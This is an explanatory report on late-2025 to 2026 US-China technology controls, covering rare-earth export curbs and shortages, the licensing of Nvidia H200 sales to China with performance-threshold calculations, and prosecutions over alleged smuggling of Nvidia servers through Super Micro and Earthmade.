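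China and the United States both extended their suspensions after the first year. On 9 November 2026, China extended the pause on the October notices until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule suspended until the same day. China then extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

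These extensions provided little certainty. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on rare earths. MOFCOM may take 45 working days (nine weeks) to decide on a licence, about as long as the extension itself. Global Trade Alert's *China* entry for Notice 61 now lists its effective date as 11 January 2027.

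The truce also left the April 2025 licensing rules in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirmed that the ban on dual-use exports to the American military remained as well. Most of the present shortage comes from the April rules and a separate tightening of controls against Japan in January 2026, so another extension of the truce will not end it.

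### Prices and lost production

The asset manager Sprott found that China shipped an average of 19.3 tonnes a month of the controlled rare-earth compounds and metals to the United States between November 2025 and September 2026. That was 75% less than before the April 2025 controls, even though most of the period fell within the truce. The figure excludes finished magnets. Shipments were also erratic, with the United States receiving about 60 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide in March 2026 and none in May or June. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers hesitated to ship even with a licence because they feared the goods would reach a forbidden user.

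Export licensing has created a large gap between prices inside and outside China. On 17 November, yttrium oxide cost about $9 a kilogram in China and $1,650 in North America, some 185 times as much. Terbium oxide cost $944 in China and about $10,500 in Europe. Gallium cost 12 times as much outside China as inside, even though China had suspended its ban on exports to the United States. Sprott, a source for these prices, sells a fund that invests in rare-earth companies outside China and so benefits from talk of scarcity, but the price agency Argus found a similar gap for yttrium.

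Japan has been the most affected country. China tightened its restrictions on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about a Taiwan emergency. In the first nine months of the year, Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell to 18 tonnes, from 887 a year earlier. Japan's total imports of the compound fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. These figures imply that Japan roughly tripled its purchases from other countries, from about 90 tonnes to 276, but replaced only about a fifth of what it had lost from China. Some of the replacement supply may itself have come from China, as the chief executive of Aclara, a rare-earth developer, suspects that much of the yttrium traded abroad left the country before the controls.

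The shortage has stopped some production, mostly at small firms early in the supply chain. Two North American coating companies told Reuters in February that they had paused part of their output, and one was turning away small and foreign customers to supply engine makers. In May, Reuters reported that a large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in monthly revenue because it could not get Chinese rare-earth licences. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected. Its suppliers are more constrained. Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes coating materials for chip equipment, had no yttrium to spare for a sales office it had just opened in China.

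Accounts differ on how long the stocks will last. EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Japanese officials and trading executives feared disruption to chip, car and defence production within months. Japan's industry minister denied that supplies were so short, but the government does not publish the size of its reserves.

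### Nexperia and the cheap chips

The quickest damage in late 2025 came from restrictions on chips that cost a few cents each. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple transistors and diodes for cars. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control over the company's decisions, saying it feared Nexperia would move production and know-how out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70% of its chips.

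Within weeks, Honda stopped a Mexican car plant and cut output in the United States and Canada. The parts were simple, but carmakers held small stocks and needed months to test and approve replacements. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China had begun to allow civilian shipments. China's leverage came from a packaging plant that had not been considered strategic, rather than from advanced chips or rare metals.

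### Security or coercion

MOFCOM gave national security and non-proliferation as its reasons. In an explanation translated in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (October 2025), it described controls on rare earths as normal international practice for goods with military uses. This argument has some merit, since the United States controls similar goods for the same stated reasons, and China kept its ban on exports to American military users when it suspended the civilian one. Chinese experts quoted in China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) present the policy as tighter oversight of strategic resources along the whole supply chain.

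The timing suggests that China was using the controls as leverage. They followed American chip restrictions in December 2024, tariffs in April 2025, the American ownership rule in October 2025 and the Japanese remarks before January 2026. In October 2026, MOFCOM also offered to keep easing rare-earth licences for Europe and said it hoped Europe would help with licences for Chinese companies in return, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). A rule that exists only to keep material out of weapons would be hard to trade this way. The same reasoning applies to the American ownership rule, which Washington also used in bargaining.

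Industrial policy may be a further motive. 吳 (2026), in *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*, cites an analysis in Japan's *Nikkei* that China restricts materials but keeps selling finished goods, which would make foreign companies more dependent on China. Japanese carmakers are reportedly considering buying more Chinese motors and magnets. If they do, the controls could bring Chinese factories more business even if no government made concessions.

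### How fast the alternatives can come

A stockpile can help immediately, but only if it is filled before a shortage. Japan's yttrium imports in 2026 have run about 76 tonnes a month below the previous year's, so covering the gap for a year would take roughly 915 tonnes. That much yttrium would cost about $8 million at the Chinese price and about $1 billion at the European price in early November, if that much were for sale. The United States announced Project Vault, a $12 billion minerals reserve, in February 2026, so it is buying many of its materials after prices have risen.

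New refineries last longer than a stockpile but arrive later. The dates for yttrium show how slowly.

| Project | Expected supply |
|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth, Colorado | A demonstration plant delivered its first yttrium oxide in November 2026 |
| Lynas, Malaysia | Its Japanese partner Sojitz expects more heavy rare earths, including yttrium, in late 2027 at the earliest; Lynas plans for yttrium by 2028 |
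| Solvay, France | Raw material from Brazil due from 2028 |
| Shin-Etsu, Fukui, Japan | A planned ¥35 billion plant able to refine 16 rare earths, including yttrium |

Supply of the magnet metals is further along. In May 2025, Lynas became the first company to produce separated heavy rare earths outside China, and Japan began importing its dysprosium and terbium that October. The United States, Japan and Australia are backing a gallium plant at an Alcoa refinery in Western Australia that is planned to produce 100 tonnes a year, about a tenth of world supply.

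Lenders hesitate to finance such plants because China could end the shortage whenever it chose. A refinery that looks profitable with yttrium at $1,650 would fail at $9. A price floor protects producers from such a fall. Under a ten-year contract, the US Defense Department guarantees MP Materials, which runs a Californian mine, $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium. If the market price is $80, the government pays the other $30. MP booked $8.1 million from the guarantee in the third quarter of 2026. But neodymium and praseodymium are two of the four rare earths that even the October rules did not cover, so this floor does little for the metals in shortest supply. By late October, Lynas had minimum prices for more than half its output, under contracts that also include sales of dysprosium and terbium.

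Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025, is meant to coordinate these efforts. Its early members include Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain, and India joined in February 2026. Members have agreed to cooperate on everything from minerals to data centres, but their declaration is not binding and does not by itself increase metal production. The coalition could help most by guaranteeing demand, since a refinery in Malaysia or France needs customers in several countries who will keep buying after Chinese supply returns. So far, Japan has found it quicker to seek supplies through Washington. At a meeting in September 2026, Japanese officials urged large American companies to press the US government to ask China for more yttrium.

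## The decision to license Nvidia H200 sales to China

US controls on advanced AI chips stayed in force throughout the rare-earth truce, but in December 2025 President Trump loosened them for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. By May 2026, BIS had licensed the sale of almost 880,000 of these chips to Chinese companies. Few reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government limited imports, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

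### How the rules measure a chip

American controls rank AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

AI models can often use short, rough numbers instead of long, precise ones. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers in bits puts both kinds of work on one scale. The H200 does 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 15,832. When the results differ, the chip's TPP is the highest one.

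Nvidia's data sheets need some care. Their headline speeds assume that the chip can skip half of its calculations because the numbers involved are zeros, and the rules ignore this shortcut. The H200's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations for 16-bit work, so the calculation has to start from half of that. For three Nvidia chips, the results are:

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

H200: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

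B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

A seller needs a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200 has more than three times that, the B200 has seven and a half times, and the H20 has about half.

A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. It stops companies from avoiding the threshold by using many small, fast chips. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the full control if its density is at least 5.92. Sellers must at least notify BIS about a lower tier of chips, which begins at a TPP of 2,400 for less dense designs and at 1,600 for those with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. This puts it just below both limits of the lower tier, almost certainly by design, since Nvidia made the chip for China.

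### Why memory bandwidth matters

The H20 is slow by TPP but good at running models. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, and it does only about two operations with each weight. So memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data, often limits how fast the model runs.

Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each, that is answering a single user. The chip must read 70 gigabytes for every token. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H200 4,800:

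H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second

H200: 4,800 / 70 ≈ 69 tokens a second

The H20 has 15% of the H200's total processing performance (TPP) but generates text 83% as fast. Its processor could handle about 2,100 tokens a second, but it spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

The H200's advantage grows when it serves many users at once, because a chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. Training also reuses weights, so it depends more on TPP. But bandwidth now matters more for training than it used to, because developers train models partly by having them write large numbers of trial answers.

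### From the first controls to the H20

BIS introduced the 4,800 threshold in October 2022, but only for chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with the same processing speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links between chips. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a performance-density test, which blocked both chips. By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy them for about a year, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

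Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked it too, with an is-informed letter that covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The administration reversed the decision in July, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to the talks on rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

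By then, the Chinese government was discouraging purchases of the H20. Its regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in the chip, which Nvidia denied. H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. American officials therefore had good reason to expect that a licence for the H200 would not guarantee sales.

### The January 2026 rule

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless there was a strong reason to grant them. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has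 a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | No, above both |

The limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200 as an example. They appear to be based more on existing products than on any estimate of how much computing power would be dangerous.

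A chip within the limits must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so companies can't design new chips to fit. An exporter may ship China no more than half the amount of a product that it has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. The Chinese buyer must prevent military users from accessing the chips, including remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

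Some of these promises would be hard for BIS to check. An exporter can count its American shipments but would find it much harder to show that no American customer waited longer because of a Chinese order, especially during a memory shortage. BIS also depends largely on the buyer for information about who uses the chips after delivery.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to China and Macau. Exports to Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. The Chinese internet company Tencent could therefore get H200s more easily for a site in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia.

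TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. On 14 January, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on these imports, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes. The chips probably take this route so that the government can tax them legally. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications, but neither prevents a tariff on imports.

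### Who received licences

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the export-control statute to publish the applications for Nvidia and AMD chips. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter of them, between December 2025 and May 2026.

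EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and, through subsidiaries, another 75,000 from AMD. Alibaba could buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, and the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video platform Kuaishou could each buy 75,000 AMD chips. Baidu could buy 43,000 Nvidia chips and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The tables, dated 11 May, mark these approvals as "Approved, not shipped".

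Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they held licences for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. McGuire described the chips as "sent to China", but the tables record only approvals, not shipments. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences. The list shows that one department considered these companies a risk while another was approving sales to them, but it does not itself forbid exports.

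The same week, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up approvals. It cited three people with knowledge of the matter. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) says two of them said Kessler had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections. Such objections matter because the Defense, State and Energy departments also review licence applications. These departments can appeal against BIS's decisions, so overruling them is not in itself improper.

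The account comes from anonymous sources. Asked about the licences, the Commerce Department said its approach followed the January rule, which it described as adding significant security requirements.

### Few deliveries

No H200s had reached China by April 2026, and in July Kessler told Congress that the number shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November several large internet companies had received about that many.

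The main obstacle came from China. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors where possible. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

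Many of the chips seem not to have reached mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that two people told Reuters about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Small quantities were reaching the mainland through intermediaries.

Nvidia's sales figures are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of that size. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000.

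The number of licensed chips doesn't match the estimated stockpile of 600,000 either. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so every H200 there should have had a licence. At least 300,000 of the chips approved by May were AMD's, leaving at most 580,000 for Nvidia. BIS may have approved more later, Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sales, and the stockpile estimate could be too high.

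On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Two explanations fit the timing. Chinese import limits had left Nvidia with little prospect of large sales, and its business in China had become a political liability at home. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted the committee's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

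### The case for selling

Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Much of that dependence comes from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which most AI developers use and which runs only on Nvidia's chips. Switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting code, and engineers who have used CUDA for years can't apply much of what they've learned. If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to switch, and every program they write for Huawei's chips makes those chips more useful to other customers.

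Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler argued in a January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Chinese companies' orders support the claim that they still prefer Nvidia. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. The cards' total list price was more than $35 billion. Companies with a good domestic alternative would be unlikely to order so many weaker foreign chips.

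The Chinese government also seems to believe that buying American chips creates dependence, which is why it limits them. Those limits weaken the argument for the sales. By allowing H200s for training and steering other work to Chinese processors, officials can use Nvidia where Huawei is weakest and still guarantee Huawei a market. The sales would then fill a gap in China's supply without doing much to keep its developers on CUDA. To create lasting dependence, Nvidia would have to sell far more chips than China has so far been willing to let in.

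Supporters also say that revenue from China pays for American research, but the amounts have been small. $2.4 billion is less than 4% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2026 alone, which was about $68 billion, and shareholders have not left the company short of money for research. The argument would be stronger if the Chinese market were fully open, since Huang has valued it at about $50 billion a year. It also applies better to AMD, which is smaller and has more to gain from each large customer.

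### The case for withholding chips

Opponents answer that China has skilled engineers, plenty of electricity and well-funded companies, so additional chips would remove its tightest constraint, computing power. Feith argues that Washington should judge success by the whole range of AI products, including cloud services and models. A chip sold to Alibaba might earn money for Nvidia but help Alibaba take customers in other countries from American cloud companies.

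The licences were large compared with what Huawei can make. Feith's estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 top-end chips from Huawei in 2026 comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and is in Nvidia B300 equivalents. A rough conversion treats every licensed chip as an H200 and gives the B300 the same TPP as the B200:

879,868 × (15,832 / 36,000) ≈ 387,000

Full delivery would have given China between two and six times as much computing power as Huawei was expected to produce that year. It would have taken only about 6% of the United States' estimated output of 6.9 million. The conversion is crude, and the Institute for Progress favours tight controls, but the conclusion would change only if its estimate for Huawei were much too low.

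Huawei's individual chips are also behind. Feith cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that finds Nvidia's best chips five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, a gap that could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, has an announced speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is about half the TPP of the H200, which dates from 2023, and less than the roughly 12,500 of Huawei's earlier 910C, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package.

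Comparing single chips makes Huawei look weaker than it is. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 910C chips with optical cables. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that the system could do about 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations per second as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, though it used around four times as much electricity. China can supply that electricity more easily than most countries can, but using five times as many chips per system makes a shortage of chips worse.

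Huawei now makes chips well above the 4,800 threshold, so the threshold no longer marks a level of performance beyond China's reach. Nvidia can reasonably argue that controls on weaker chips give sales to a competitor. Opponents can reply that China still cannot make enough chips, and that even an ordinary one adds to China's total computing power.

### Chipmaking equipment

Huawei's output depends on how many advanced wafers Chinese foundries can process, which in turn depends on the controls on chipmaking machines. The October 2022 rules also restricted American equipment and expert help for Chinese plants making advanced logic and memory. Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. In December 2024, the United States extended its controls to more types of machine and to high-bandwidth memory.

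Chinese chip plants have no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC, the country's largest foundry, uses older machines that use 193-nanometre light. These machines can't print the finest details in one exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern for a layer into several and prints them one after another. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which showed that the method works at commercial scale.

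Each additional exposure takes machine time, however, and has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres. Misalignments ruin chips, especially large ones such as AI processors. The equipment controls have therefore made advanced chips slower and more expensive for China to produce, but have not stopped it from making them.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made more than two million silicon dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, after intermediaries concealed that Huawei was the customer. Past Ascend sales therefore overstate what Chinese plants can produce on their own. High-bandwidth memory also constrains Huawei's production, and SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that it would be a tighter limit than the supply of logic dies.

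The equipment controls also have large gaps. Feith complains that Chinese plants still buy machines, parts and servicing from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and that American firms use loopholes to export from factories abroad. ASML earned about 36% of its revenue in China in 2024. Most of its sales there were lawful, since buyers can use many of the same machines to make older kinds of chips.

China is also trying to build the extreme-ultraviolet machines it cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A machine that works in a laboratory is still far from one that can run all day in a factory. If the project succeeds, though, the strongest equipment control will lose most of its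 effect.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

Chinese developers describe a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less computing power than leading American developers used. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research.

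Executives are unlikely to have invented the shortage, because reporting one tells customers that the company cannot keep up, though they may exaggerate it to excuse weak results or win government support. Prices also support their claims. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. China's import limits, as well as the American controls, may account for part of the rise.

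The quality of Chinese models is weaker evidence that the controls work. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. If computing power alone determined how good models are, the gap should have grown as American companies built much larger data centres.

Chinese developers had other ways to keep up. They had H800s bought before the 2023 rule, and some used smuggled or rented chips or trained their models on the answers of American models. They also published methods that needed less computing power, which the chip shortage may have encouraged. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, so a steady gap could mean either that the controls failed or that they kept China from catching up.

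Measuring the gap in months also compares only each side's best model, and a company needs far more chips to serve hundreds of millions of users than to train one good model. Lin's complaint and the orders for three million weaker graphics cards both suggest that the shortage is most severe in serving users. H200s in the quantities BIS licensed would have eased it considerably because the chip's memory bandwidth suits it to running models, although Chinese officials wanted to reserve it for training.

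## The smuggling of Nvidia servers and proposals to track chips

While licensed H200s waited in Hong Kong, American prosecutors were charging people with sending Nvidia chips to China without a licence. Their largest case involves about $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. On 8 December 2026 they extended the case to Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. One defendant has pleaded guilty, and the others have not gone to trial.

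Prosecutors say the smugglers set out fake servers for inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would add an electronic location check that a fake server could not pass.

### How the scheme allegedly worked

Prosecutors first described the case in March 2026, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. They charged three people with conspiring to divert servers, which means moving lawfully sold goods to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. The three were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

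Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to the indictment, and nobody involved had a licence to send them to China.

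Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they gave a definite figure. News reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. The remaining servers may also have gone to China, but a court has yet to hear the evidence.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Liaw allegedly pressed the compliance team to hurry its reviews.

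The defendants also staged thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses that Company-1 rented. Super Micro's auditors came in August 2025, and the Commerce Department planned a post-shipment verification for that December, in which officials check that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Before the December visit, prosecutors say, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

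A server's serial number is useful to an inspector only if it can't be moved to another machine. Switching on a sample of the servers and reading the identifier from each chip would have been a much harder test to fake.

### Megaspeed and the alleged military link

The December indictment replaces the one from March and adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Shao of financing the purchases, coordinating shipments to China, and using his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers.

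Super Micro put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors say Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. An order from Japan, a close American ally, would probably have attracted less attention.

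Company-1 and Megaspeed are probably different companies, because Company-1 was still receiving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in April and May 2025, after the hold on Megaspeed. If they are different, prosecutors are describing at least two routes to China through the same Super Micro executives, and the hold closed only one of them.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June 2025. The next month, Liaw allegedly texted Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for new servers and asked him to order 256 quickly. Such a list works only if companies further down the supply chain apply it to the real buyer as well as the named one.

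The Justice Department alleges that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, and that his customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). These allegations concern who paid for the servers and who received them. They would not by themselves establish how the servers were used, since a company that makes radar parts could also resell servers or rent them out.

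*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report in which American intelligence sources said several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. The defendants face export, smuggling and fraud charges, but not espionage charges.

### Pleas and replies

| Defendant | Position | Status in December 2026 |
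|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Super Micro co-founder | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang | Manager at Super Micro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Sun | Outside broker | Pleaded guilty in October |
| Shao | Owner of several Chinese companies | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea covered four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The export conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two conspiracy charges up to five years each. The plea establishes Sun's guilt and makes the general account more credible, but the government still has to prove its case against Liaw.

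Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the accused had deceived the company, which cut ties with them and opened an investigation under its independent directors. Megaspeed has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. It was unclear whether Shao had a lawyer who could comment, according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

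Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. He also said under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer".

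That fairly describes the alleged scheme, in which Nvidia supplied Super Micro, which supplied Company-1. But Nvidia could still act against a buyer further down the supply chain. Huang testified that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because the company would not open some boxes for inspection, according to *Fortune*. Nvidia is short of chips to sell, so if it turns away customers who refuse an inspection, it can sell to others.

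Huang resigned in November after revelations about a relationship with Megaspeed's former head, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. The export-control concern is whether Nvidia's staff could independently check a large customer when their chief executive had a personal tie to it. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, and the indictment does not accuse Megaspeed's former head of wrongdoing.

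### Earthmade and other cases

In a second large case, which involves no insider at a manufacturer, federal agents arrested Greg Lui on 1 October 2026. Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of smuggling servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

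Part of the money came from two Malaysian shipping companies, which paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. One of the alleged conspirators later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. Kovar asked Lui and Earthmade for comment and reported no reply or plea.

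An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, while the account of the 27 servers mentions only a buyer based in China. A sale to the government would be more serious for national security, but the distinction matters little to the charges because the servers needed a licence for either buyer.

Both cases involve false end users and Southeast Asian intermediaries, but they suggest different remedies. Super Micro's compliance staff noticed something wrong, and their own executives allegedly worked against them, so a stronger compliance department might have helped. A small reseller whose owner is the smuggler has nobody inside to report it. Only its supplier, or a bank that sees a shipping firm paying for servers, could notice.

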